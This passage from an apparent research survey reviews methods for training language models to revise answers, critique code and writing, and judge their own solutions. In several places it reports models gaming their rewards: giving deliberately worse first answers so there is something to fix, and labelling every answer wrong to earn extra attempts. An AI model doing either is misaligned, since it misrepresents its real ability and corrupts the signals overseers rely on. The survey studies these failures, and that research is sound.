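| Ordinary RL on two attempts | 62.1% → 64.0% | 33.3% → 35.4% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| SCoRe | 61.9% → 63.9% | 32.0% → 35.2% | 34.8% → 37.4% |
| PAG | 62.2% → 65.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% | 36.3% → 38.3% |

SCoRe's gain over single-attempt RL replicates well. Its final answers beat that method's first answers by 2.3 to 2.8 points, very close to the 2.6 points for Gemini. However, the case for two stages does not replicate, because ordinary RL on two attempts did as well as SCoRe on two of the models and was half a point behind on the third. It did this well even though the smallest model, the one whose training curves Jiang and colleagues show, soon stopped changing most of its answers.

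One possible reason is that revision did less harm to these models before training. It lowered their scores by about two points at most, while it lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's by 11.2. Most of SCoRe's gain on MATH came from eliminating that drop.

Cho and colleagues could not complete Stage I with Qwen2.5 1.5B on programming tasks. The penalty on the first answer grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. They think this was because the model rarely revised its answers. Of its wrong second answers, 93% were almost identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the two answers are nearly the same text, a penalty for changing the first also discourages changes to the second, while the reward encourages them. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned the model until its second answers differed from its first, and Stage I then ran without collapsing.

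Their own method, CoCoS, drops the penalty and uses the compromise reward described above. It also scores each program by the share of tests it passes, to reward partial progress. On the programming benchmark MBPP, accuracy rose from 45.0% on the first attempt to 54.2% on the second. With an all-or-nothing reward, second-attempt accuracy was 51.2%. The paper's baseline of 9.0% exaggerates the overall gain, because it comes from a version of the model that Cho and colleagues had already fine-tuned on other code and tested without examples. The original model scored 43.8% with three examples in the prompt, so CoCoS barely improved the first answer and nearly all of its benefit came from revision.

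In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) used SCoRe to train Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They then tested how each model responded when another model argued for a different answer, a situation it had not been trained on. SCoRe raised average first-answer accuracy from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. Plain accuracy training raised Gemma's accuracy higher, to 37.0%.

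But SCoRe did little to improve how the models judged opposing arguments. When the first answer was right and the argument wrong, Qwen kept its answer 49.6% of the time, slightly less than the 53.4% before training. Gemma improved from 24.8% to 31.9%, but still gave up about two thirds of its right answers. These runs lasted 250 and 100 steps, compared with 3,000 for Gemini on MATH, and longer training might have done more. However, SCoRe's training contains no opposing arguments, and a low break rate after a mild request to look again evidently does not guarantee a low one after a persuasive wrong argument.

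### Letting the model decide whether to revise

SCoRe always asks for a second answer. A model that could leave correct answers alone would save computation and have fewer chances to make them wrong. In PAG, the model writes an answer, then writes a check that ends in a verdict, and tries again only if the verdict is "wrong". The model earns a reward for each correct answer and each accurate verdict. Jiang and colleagues train PAG in a single stage of RL, with no warm-up. When they made the model revise regardless of the verdict, it quickly stopped changing its answers.

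When rewards from the second answer also counted towards the verdict on the first, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because doing so gave it another attempt and another chance of reward. Crediting each turn separately prevented this. Jiang and colleagues also trained with up to four attempts instead of two, which raised accuracy after eight attempts by 1.0 point. SCoRe's limit of one round may therefore be partly due to training on only one round of correction.

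*S²R* (2025) returns to fine-tuning on examples as the first step, using solutions that contain checks and corrections. It then applies RL with rewards for either the outcome or the steps. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives each of the four transitions its own reward. Successful correction earns a bonus, and changing a right answer to a wrong one gets the largest penalty. Rewriting an answer that was already right is also penalized, while not revising scores zero.

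*ReVISE* (2025) trains a model to write a special marker when it judges that its answer needs work. In one experiment, a comparison version discarded the first attempt whenever the marker appeared and answered again from scratch. Revising worked better, which suggests that the model was using its first attempt rather than just guessing again. However, how well ReVISE works depends heavily on the model and task. In tests by Cho and colleagues on MBPP, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 34.6% to 41.2% but lowered that of a small DeepSeek programming model from 48.6% to 47.6%.

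The same question applies to Ding and colleagues' remedy for their model's deliberately wrong first answers. They initially exclude the first answer from the update, and later include it only when both answers are right or both are wrong. They also create corrections artificially, because fewer than 1% of the model's responses went from wrong to right during RL, even when it was prompted to correct itself. They take eight responses to a question, split each at the marker, recombine the halves into 64 pairs, and favour the pairs that go from wrong to right.

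The resulting model averaged 71.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 70.7% for the best ordinary RL. Without the recombined pairs it scored 67.4%, so its advantage over ordinary RL depended on these artificial corrections. But the model wrote the second half of each recombined pair after a different first half, so training on these pairs may teach it to solve the problem again rather than to find what went wrong.

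### Training without reference answers

All of these methods need known answers during training. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a vote. The model answers each question 32 times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. TTRL, an earlier method that relied on voting alone, had a different kind of collapse. Training made the model more consistent, including in its errors, and with Qwen3 1.7B the share of accurate rewards fell from about 95% to 80%.

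CoVerRL therefore has the same model check a sample of the majority answers, and drops the question unless most of them pass. The model also learns to check from the vote, treating the majority answer as correct and the rarest answer as wrong. When a check finds an error, the model revises its answer and earns a reward if the new one matches the majority. With Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 43.8% before revision to 45.8% after, while TTRL's was 41.1% both times.

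A wrong answer can still win the vote and pass the checks. Even late in training, about 12% of the answers that CoVerRL treated as correct for Qwen3 1.7B were wrong. The method works because the original model is right often enough for its most common answer to be a useful guide, which may not be true for much harder questions.

### Design choices and signs of collapse

The results suggest measuring how a model revises its answers before choosing a training method. If it often changes right answers to wrong ones, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did, almost any training that discourages needless changes will show a large gain. If it hardly changes anything, Stage I may fail, and the model may first need examples of real revision. Ordinary RL on two attempts is easy to try and did well on the open models, so it is a sensible baseline for more elaborate methods.

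How to reward the two answers is less settled. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that reproduces a chart, also uses two stages and a bonus for improvement, but it worked best when the main reward depended only on the final answer. Its first stage generates several revisions of the same first answer, so differences in reward come from the revisions and not from the quality of the first answer.

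Several of the failures above are easy to miss if one looks only at final accuracy. These measurements can reveal them during training:

| Measurement | Warning sign | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that change on revision | Falls towards zero | Kumar and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues |
| First-answer accuracy | Falls while the gain from revision grows | Cho and colleagues |
| First answer compared with the reasoning before it | Sound reasoning, wrong answer | Ding and colleagues |
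| Drift of first answers from the original model | Grows out of control in Stage I | Cho and colleagues |
| Verdicts on the model's own answers | Almost all "wrong" | Jiang and colleagues |
| Agreement among repeated answers, when training on votes | Rises while accuracy stalls | Pan and colleagues |

A falling share of changed answers is ambiguous by itself, because a model that gets more questions right on the first attempt has fewer answers to change. The fix rate is more informative because it counts only answers that needed changing. First-answer accuracy also needs to be compared with that of single-attempt RL. Abbasloo and Cheng saw models give worse first answers so that they had something to correct, and they note that ordinary training raises first-answer accuracy anyway. First-answer accuracy could therefore rise during training even if the model were giving worse first answers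 than it could.

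## Training critics that write useful criticism

The methods described so far train the model that gives the answer. One can also train a critic, a model that reads a question and an answer and writes comments on the answer's faults. A person can use these comments to judge the answer, and the answering model can use them to revise it.

RL needs a score for every critique, but critiques are harder to score than final answers. A program can compare a final answer with a reference answer, but there are many ways to describe a fault, and an accurate critique may still be unhelpful. Researchers have mostly scored critiques by asking people which ones are better or by checking whether they lead to better revisions.

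### Faults a model can detect but not describe

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early OpenAI project, trained models with SFT alone, on examples written by people, and used neither score. The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. A single model learned to write the summary, judge whether it had a flaw, describe the flaw and revise the summary. The critic therefore had access to everything the summariser had learned.

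Labellers who saw up to eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more faults than labellers working alone. The increase could have come from labellers accepting critiques of faults that weren't there, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. The people who wrote these summaries considered 71% of the critiques from assisted labellers valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted labellers, so the help did not make labellers noticeably less accurate.

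The project also compared three abilities on one scale to test whether the model could describe the flaws it could detect. For generating, the measure was the quality of a single answer. For judging, the model wrote two answers and picked the one it rated less likely to have a flaw. For criticising, it wrote a critique of each answer, a person rated how serious the faults were, and the answer with the less serious faults was chosen. A perfect choice between two answers beats a random pick from the same two 75% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

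Judging and criticising both led to better answers than generating alone, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summaries, judging worked better than criticising, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. The model seemed to detect flaws that it did not describe. Judging also worked better on satisfiability problems, but criticising worked better on addition and reading comprehension.

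Saunders and colleagues offer another possible explanation for the gap on summaries. The model might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries are often flawed, and rate a summary lower without detecting a particular flaw. In that case, there would be no unstated critique for training to elicit.

### Critiques scored by people

Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic with RL. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that criticises Python code written by ChatGPT. Each critique quotes passages of the code and comments on each one.

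A person who rates critiques of code needs to know what is wrong with the code. Otherwise the rater may be unable to check an obscure claim, or may miss the same bug that the critic missed. OpenAI dealt with this by having the raters plant bugs themselves. The full procedure has five steps:

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to insert subtle bugs and describes each one as if reporting it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractor checks that an existing critic misses each one in at least one of three tries.
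2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rates whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it left out other serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall.
3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
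4. The critic writes new critiques, the reward model scores them, and RL makes high-scoring critiques more likely. The algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a second network to predict the expected reward.
5. When the critic is in use, a search generates many critiques and selects one.

Most of the training data came from altered code. When McAleese and colleagues left this code out, the critics did much worse in automated tests on both natural and planted errors. They suspect this was because raters agreed less often without a known bug to refer to, which made the reward model less reliable.

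The search addresses a trade-off between coverage and false alarms. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial complaint. To get longer critiques, the search program writes the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the model to pick out another passage and comment on it. The program samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends each of them in the same way, for four rounds in total. This produces 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques. The program then picks the one with the highest value of

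reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. The user can therefore adjust this balance by changing λ, without retraining the critic. For the main results, McAleese and colleagues used a setting that produced four quoted passages on average.

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural errors that a human rater had already found in ChatGPT's code. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on natural errors and in over 80% on planted bugs. The 63% figure is the better guide to real use, because planted bugs closely resemble the training data. But the natural errors were relatively easy for people, since someone had already caught each one.

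The human critics were contractors from the group that rates ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. They made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the programming library in question. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely do better, so the study compared the models with OpenAI's usual raters, not the best human reviewers.

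They also trained critics from models of different sizes and found that larger models missed fewer planted bugs. Extending that trend, they estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times more pretraining compute to match the critic. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it covers only planted bugs and the critic without the search.

On natural errors, the critic without the search covered fewer of the serious problems than ChatGPT did. It made fewer claims, though a larger share of them were correct, and it had received less training overall than ChatGPT. When McAleese and colleagues compared it with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, it found more of the natural errors and made fewer false claims. The training therefore helped on natural errors too, but there is no reason to assume that it helped as much there as 30 times more compute would.

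CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT, but still much more often than people did. An invented bug can do harm if it persuades a rater to mark down good code.

When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own critiques, though more than those of people working alone. The edited critiques covered about as many serious problems as CriticGPT's and far more than those of unaided people. No setting of the search gave CriticGPT alone such a good balance between finding serious problems and avoiding false alarms. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so their main contribution was apparently to remove bad comments.

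OpenAI ultimately wanted to train better models by giving them more accurate ratings. McAleese and colleagues did not test this, because it would have required one full training run with the critic and another without it. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but noted that a critic could also add consistent errors of its own to the ratings.

### Critiques scored by the revision

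Human ratings are expensive, and a critique that looks good to a rater may not help the answering model. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training the same critics. One used a judge model's preferences between pairs of critiques, and the other, RCO, scored critiques only by their effect on the answer.

In RCO, the answering model writes five revisions based on each critique, and the judge model compares each revision with the first answer. The critique's score is

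utility = (revisions preferred + ½ × ties) / number of comparisons

With Llama 3 8B as the critic, average utility on new questions rose from 75.8% before training to 84.3% after RCO. Training on preferences between critiques instead lowered it to 72.9%. The three critics ranked the same way by accuracy on MATH, where the right answers are known. The answering models' accuracy rose from 17.1% before revision to 25.4% with the untrained critic, 32.3% with the RCO critic and 21.9% with the critic trained on preferences.

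Human evaluations gave some support to the idea that the critique people prefer can differ from the one that leads to the better revision. On question answering, evaluators preferred the preference-trained critic's critique in 40.0% of cases and RCO's in 32.5%. But they preferred the revisions that followed RCO's critiques, by 47.5% to 37.5%. The comparison covered only 40 answers, so these differences amount to three and four answers. The evaluators found the preference-trained critiques more thorough, but Yu and colleagues observed that the suggestions in those critiques were often vague.

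In programming, unit tests can replace the judge model. The CTRL method of Xie and colleagues uses two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a generator that writes and revises programs and a critic that comments on them. Training changes only the critic, and its objective is to maximise

J(θ) = E[R(y)]

Here θ stands for the critic's weights, y is the program the generator writes after reading the critique, and R(y) is 1 if y passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Each critique contains an analysis of the generator's previous program, suggestions for improving it and a verdict on whether it is correct. In use, the critic receives no test results, and revision stops once its verdict is "correct".

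Most critiques by the untrained model do not lead to a successful revision, so RL would have little to reinforce. CTRL therefore begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model first writes critiques with the help of hints based on test results. The hint is a request for brief praise if the program passed every test, a suggestion to start again if it failed completely, or the error message and failed test if it passed only some. Xie and colleagues then train the critic to write the same critiques without the hints.

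The second stage is RL with GRPO. The critic writes several critiques of the same program, the generator makes one revision from each, and critiques that lead to a passing program become more likely.

This training signal is noisy because chance enters twice, once in the choice of critique and again in the revision. Suppose that one critique leads to a correct program 30% of the time and another does so 20% of the time. If the generator revises once from each, the better critique gets the higher reward in only 24% of cases (0.3 × 0.8). The worse one gets it in 14% (0.2 × 0.7), and in the remaining 62% the rewards are equal. In general, if q is a critique's chance of success, the variance of the reward is

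Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

Only the first term reflects differences between critiques, since the second comes from random variation in the revisions. RCO reduces the second term by averaging over five revisions, which requires generating and judging all of them. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but its value network could not reliably predict how useful a critique would be, and training was unstable, so they switched to GRPO.

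These results are for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The last two columns compare the final version of each program with the first, as shares of all programs.

| Source of the critique | Accuracy | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Untrained model with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0% |
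| Critic after SFT | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL, one critique | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| CTRL, two critiques | 14.18% | 7.27% | 0.97% |
| CTRL, three critiques | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

Without test results, one critique from the fully trained critic was as useful as one from the untrained model with test results. GPT-4o is much better at programming, but its critique was slightly less useful than the trained critic's, raising accuracy to 10.67%.

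SFT alone did not improve the final programs. The SFT critic fixed more programs than the untrained model did, but it broke about 38% of those that were right at first. RL lowered this break rate to about 11% and raised the fix rate from 3.8% to 5.1%. The share of all programs broken, 0.85% in the table, is small mainly because so few were right to begin with. When starting accuracy is this low, revision can raise overall accuracy even if the break rate is twice the fix rate.

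If these two rates had stayed constant, accuracy would have reached 15.0% after two critiques and 17.8% after three. It actually reached 14.2% and 15.2%, probably because the remaining errors were harder to fix. The second and third rounds still added 3.4 points in total, even though the critic had trained only on single revisions.

### What a successful revision leaves open

A better second answer does not prove that the critique was good, because the model might have improved its answer anyway. Saunders and colleagues had already found that their larger models could improve a summary without any critique. Picking the best of eight such revisions seemed to work at least as well as revising from a selected critique.

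In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), Kim, Khalifa and colleagues measured this effect on writing tasks. Qwen3-8B revised the same first drafts using different kinds of feedback. The first drafts scored 72.33 out of 100 on average.

| Feedback | Gain from revision |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on a different draft | +0.55 |
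| The same critic's comments on this draft | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain with the trained critic also occurred without any critique. But the matching critique worked far better than a mismatched one, so the model was responding to the critique's content and not just to being criticised.

The improvement that comes from a second try alone is less of a problem for training with GRPO than for measuring results. If it is the same for every critique of a given answer, subtracting the group's average reward removes it. Lucky revisions add noise but do not systematically favour bad critiques. A critique that succeeds by containing the solution is more worrying, because it earns the same reward as one that explains the error, and the answering model may only have to copy the solution. Such copying could account for part of the gain in any experiment where the critic is better at the task than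 the model it criticises.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether the critic correctly judged the first answer. In CTRL, the critic's combined score for recognising passing and failing programs rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during SFT, when the hints contained the test results. RL, which rewarded the critic for successful revisions, then raised the score only to 69.1.

### Judging separately from helping

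In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied what a critic learns from such rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to criticise solutions to GSM8K problems and tried three versions of the reward. The first was 1 if the revised answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The second was the revised answer's score minus the original answer's score. The third was 1 if a wrong answer became right, 0.2 if a right answer stayed right, and 0 otherwise.

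The first two rewards made the critic too cautious, so it broke fewer right answers but hardly got better at fixing wrong ones. These two rewards differ only by the score of the first answer, which the critic cannot change, so they have the same effect on average. The last reward made the critic too aggressive, so it fixed more wrong answers but did not reliably break fewer right ones. With each reward, the critic got better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other kind.

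The condition for revision to be worthwhile helps explain both results. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 66%, so if a critic cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, calling for changes raises accuracy only if the fix rate is more than 1.9 times the break rate. Such a critic would often do best by leaving answers alone. With the last reward, breaking a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2, so calling for changes increases the expected reward if the fix rate is more than 0.4 times the break rate. The critic can then get more reward by calling for changes that lower accuracy. A critic that was better at telling right answers from wrong ones could avoid both leaving wrong answers alone and calling for harmful changes.

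Critique-RL therefore trains judgement first. In Stage I, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the first answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In Stage II, the reward is

r(second answer) + 0.2 × r(verdict)

together with a penalty for drifting away from the critic that came out of Stage I. On MATH, the critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a critic trained with CTRL. Only 36.9% of the first answers were right, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored 63.1%. CTRL's judgement was only about six points better than that.

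The effect on the final answers was smaller. Accuracy after revision was 48.6% with Critique-RL and 46.1% with CTRL, a difference of 2.5 points, compared with 13.5 points for the critics' judgement. A critic can recognize a wrong answer without knowing how to fix it, and the answering model may fail to fix it even with good advice. Training on verdicts alone gave 45.9% accuracy after revision, and skipping Stage I gave 47.6%.

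### Filtering critiques from a small model

The critics in this comparison were trained without a stronger model as a teacher. Xi and colleagues prompted a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to write critiques and kept those that led to a correct revision. Fine-tuning a critic on these critiques raised accuracy on MATH from 36.9% to 44.2%. That is 7.3 of the 11.7 points the full method gained, though revising without any critique might have produced some of this improvement.

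On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, the same fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%. The filter can keep a bad critique if the revision succeeds by luck, which is especially likely when there are only a few answer options. Critique-RL, which starts from this fine-tuned critic, reached 56.7%. Filtered critiques from a weak model therefore seem to be an easy way to start training a critic, but not a safe replacement for RL.

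### Teaching the answering model to resist bad criticism

Even a good critic will sometimes be wrong, so the answering model has to decide which comments to follow. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the answering model. The model answers a science question, receives a short comment that opposes the answer, supports it or neutrally asks for a check, and then answers again. The comment's stance does not depend on whether the answer is right, so always following the comment is a poor strategy.

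ReCrit gives a separate reward for each of the four possible outcomes.

| First answer → second answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong → right | +1.0 |
| Right → right | +0.6 |
| Right → wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong → wrong | −0.1 |

A right second answer earns 1.1 more reward than a wrong one if the first answer was wrong, and 1.6 more if the first was right. The reward therefore puts more weight on keeping right answers than on fixing wrong ones.

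In Xu and colleagues' experiments with a 9-billion-parameter model, revision produced a net gain of 0.17 points, averaged over three tests, when they rewarded only the final answer. Rewarding the four outcomes separately raised the gain to 4.21 points, before they had tuned the reward weights. Most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers, since the share of questions on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell only from 3.7% to 3.3%. Tuning the reward weights and focusing training on the second answer lowered that share to 1.7%.

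The complete system also includes another model that reads the exchange and chooses a final answer. This raised the net gain to 8.97 points, but the share of right answers lost went back up to 4.6%. With a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, the system also made much better use of a request to look again but did not become more resistant to wrong criticism. It fixed wrong answers on 16.5% of chemistry questions, compared with 1.0% for the original model, but lost right answers on 6.0%, up from 1.5%.

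### Critics that change with the model they criticise

A critique that helps one model may be useless to another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model rated critiques from larger critics more highly, but a given answering model improved hardly more with them than with critiques from smaller critics. Given the same critiques, larger answering models followed them more closely and improved more. They concluded that a critic should train with the model it will advise.

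Their reward, TAIScore, is also meant to measure whether the critique caused the improvement. A judge model reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision together, then gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the revision follows it and whether that aspect of the answer improves. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way produced the gain of 2.78 points in the feedback experiment. Training the same critic only on the quality of the revision produced a gain of 2.11 points, and training it only on the quality of the critique produced 1.90. An untrained critic with 120 billion parameters produced 1.49.

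They then used the critic to improve the answering model's first drafts through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each pair consisted of a successful revision and the draft it came from, so the model learned to write on its first attempt what it would otherwise have written after criticism. Qwen3-8B's score rose by 3.63 points with a critic trained on Qwen3-8B itself, and by 2.75 and 2.29 points with critics trained on two smaller models.

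As the answering model improves, its mistakes change, and a critic trained on the old ones may become less useful. Kim and colleagues therefore alternated between training the critic and training the answering model for three rounds. The final score was 76.72, compared with 75.96 when they trained each only once on the same total number of examples. The gain was small, but human evaluators preferred the alternating version on 36 of 50 prompts and the version trained once on 5.

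Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, applied the same idea to agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as shopping on a website or searching for information. Their method, ECHO, updates the agent and the critic together. If the agent's score rises from s₀ to s₁ after a critique, the critic earns

ln((1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η))

where η is a small constant. This gives more credit for improving a nearly perfect attempt. If η is negligible, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.69, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.06. The aim is to keep the critic looking for minor faults once the agent has stopped making obvious ones.

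Qwen3-4B averaged 77.9 over four environments when trained with ECHO and 70.6 with ordinary GRPO. But the GRPO agent trained without a critic, so the difference combines the benefit of having a critic with the benefit of keeping it up to date. The experiment by Kim and colleagues better separates these benefits and suggests that updating the critic contributes less than having one.

### A separate critic or self-critique

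The best argument for a separate critic is that it can help a model that can't be retrained. Xie and colleagues paired their critic with GPT-4o, which solved 20.6% of the CodeContests problems on its own. Five rounds of criticism from the much weaker Qwen critic raised this to 25.5%, while five rounds of self-criticism left it at 20.6%. A critic that is weaker at programming can evidently still be useful if it has been trained to criticise.

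It is less clear how strong a critic has to be without such training. Xie and colleagues tested untrained models of three sizes, giving the critic the test results, and concluded that critics weaker than the generator usually do harm. But their figures include only three such pairs. Relative to its original value, accuracy fell by 9% in one, stayed the same in another and rose by 30% in the third. All the changes in the experiment seem to amount to a few solved problems, so they do not support a firm rule.

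A separate critic, even a copy of the same model, may also avoid the blind spot that Tsui found models have for their own errors, because it receives the answer as someone else's text.

Self-critique is simpler because there is only one model to train and run. As the model changes, the critic changes with it, so the two stay matched without the alternating training that Kim and colleagues used. Self-critique may also improve as models grow. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, yet their critiques of their own summaries were more often helpful.

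The drawback is that one model can then earn reward both for its answers and for its judgement of them, and it may learn to use one to raise the reward for the other. This happened with PAG before Jiang and colleagues credited the verdict and the revision separately. A separate critic makes it easier to keep the two rewards apart but does not guarantee it, because a critic rewarded only for the revision also has an incentive to give whatever verdict leads to the best second answer, true or not.

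## Training a model to grade its own work

A model that criticises itself needs to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. RL on final answers gives a model practice at solving problems but does not reliably teach it this skill.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems in two ways. One version was rewarded only for its answers. The other also graded some of its own solutions in every round and was rewarded when its grade matched the grade a program gave. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rewarded only for answers graded its own solutions correctly 26.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the one also rewarded for grading.

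These figures probably exaggerate the difference in judgement. The scale had separate grades for wrong answers and for answers in the wrong format, and only an exact match counted, so a model that had never practised with the scale was at a disadvantage. A small model also gets most hard problems wrong, so it can score well by grading nearly all its answers as wrong. The improvement was largest on the hardest tests, where this would work best.

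### Rewarding nothing but the verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, designed their training to rule out that shortcut. They trained three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps, either only to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. Each round of training in judgement had four steps:

1. The model answers each question in a batch several times, and a program marks the answers.
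2. The researchers discard malformed or overlong answers, along with any question that the model got wrong every time.
3. From the rest they select answers to many different questions, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model sees a question with one of these answers and decides whether the answer is correct. It earns reward for a correct verdict.

Half of the answers are right, so a model that always gives the same verdict is correct only half the time. The answers are also on-policy, so training covers the errors the model currently makes.

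Chen and colleagues then had each model judge solutions written by a different model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often the verdicts were correct.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on solving problems had no effect on the smallest model's ability to judge answers and made the middle-sized model worse at it. For the largest model, it improved judging almost as much as training on judging did. The asymmetry between solving and judging may therefore shrink as models grow, though three models from one family are too few to show a trend.

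### What practice at judging does for solving

More surprisingly, the models trained only to judge were about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. Average accuracy over six mathematics tests was 21.7% for the smallest model trained to judge and 20.2% for the same size trained to solve. The corresponding figures were 29.5% and 28.5% for the middle model, and 38.4% and 38.9% for the largest.

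For the smallest model, at least, training to solve was easy to match because it had improved the model by only ten problems out of 500. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote over the model's answers to these MATH problems, and it scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training differed more on individual tests than their averages suggest. The model trained to judge scored 74.7% on MATH, compared with 70.9% for the model trained to solve, but only 11.7% compared with 18.1% on the 2025 problems from AIME, a hard American school competition.

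The models trained to judge also wrote much shorter solutions. The largest model used 1,152 tokens on average, about a quarter of the 4,458 used by the version trained to solve. Chen and colleagues think that better judgement lets a model check its work only when something is wrong. A simpler possibility is that RL on solving made the solutions longer, while RL on verdicts left their length roughly unchanged.

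To test whether the models caught errors as they worked, Chen and colleagues took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and let each model continue. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than the other two versions, and training to solve helped only marginally. This supports their explanation, but the mistakes were planted, and models in Wu and colleagues' experiments recognised planted errors far more often than natural ones.

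Practice at solving problems and practice at judging solutions work better together. Chen and colleagues alternated between training models to solve problems for a number of steps and training them to judge the solutions they had just produced. This raised the three models' average accuracy by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points over training only to solve. Mixing both tasks into every step did worse than alternating at all three model sizes, and at 7 billion parameters it did worse than training only to solve.

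All of these experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters and mathematics problems with known final answers. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for larger models or other subjects.

### Judgement can get worse during ordinary RL

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes a broader experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After SFT, the researchers used RL to train five copies, one each on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, and office tasks that require tools, and a sixth copy on all five at once. Each model then judged its own answers, seeing either the final answer alone or the full reasoning as well.

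Models that solved more problems tended to be better at judging final answers (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging answers shown with the full reasoning (−0.53). When the reasoning was shown, the average judging score was 83.3 after SFT, 77.0 after RL on mathematics, 58.1 after RL on all five areas, and 91.1 after RL on the office tasks. The researchers suggest that working with tools teaches a model to check each step, because it has to read the result of one action before choosing the next.

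After RL on all five areas, scores fell on all four tests. The largest drop, from 72.3 to 27.5, was on a test where answers had to follow instructions such as a length limit. The researchers explain this drop by saying that the reasoning often includes a plan to follow the instruction, and the judge credits the plan without checking the result. But this model followed about 94% of such instructions, so a judge that accepted answers too readily should have scored very well. If the score is simple accuracy, the model must have rejected most of its right answers.

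Comparisons between these models are also rough because each judged a different set of answers. Still, RL on mathematics slightly improved judgement of mathematics, from 91.8 to 93.8, though it worsened judgement of science questions, from 73.4 to 56.2.

### A verifier for proofs

A program could mark the answers in these experiments, but it can't mark a mathematical proof written in ordinary language. A correct final answer can also rest on faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier, a model that judges proofs, and used its scores as the reward when training a model to write proofs.

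They collected 17,503 problems from a website for competition mathematics and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap got 0. The verifier learned through RL to write an analysis of each proof, listing any faults, and to end with a score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, its reward is

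1 − |s′ − s|

provided that the analysis has the required format. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof therefore earns 0.5, and one that gives it 1 earns nothing.

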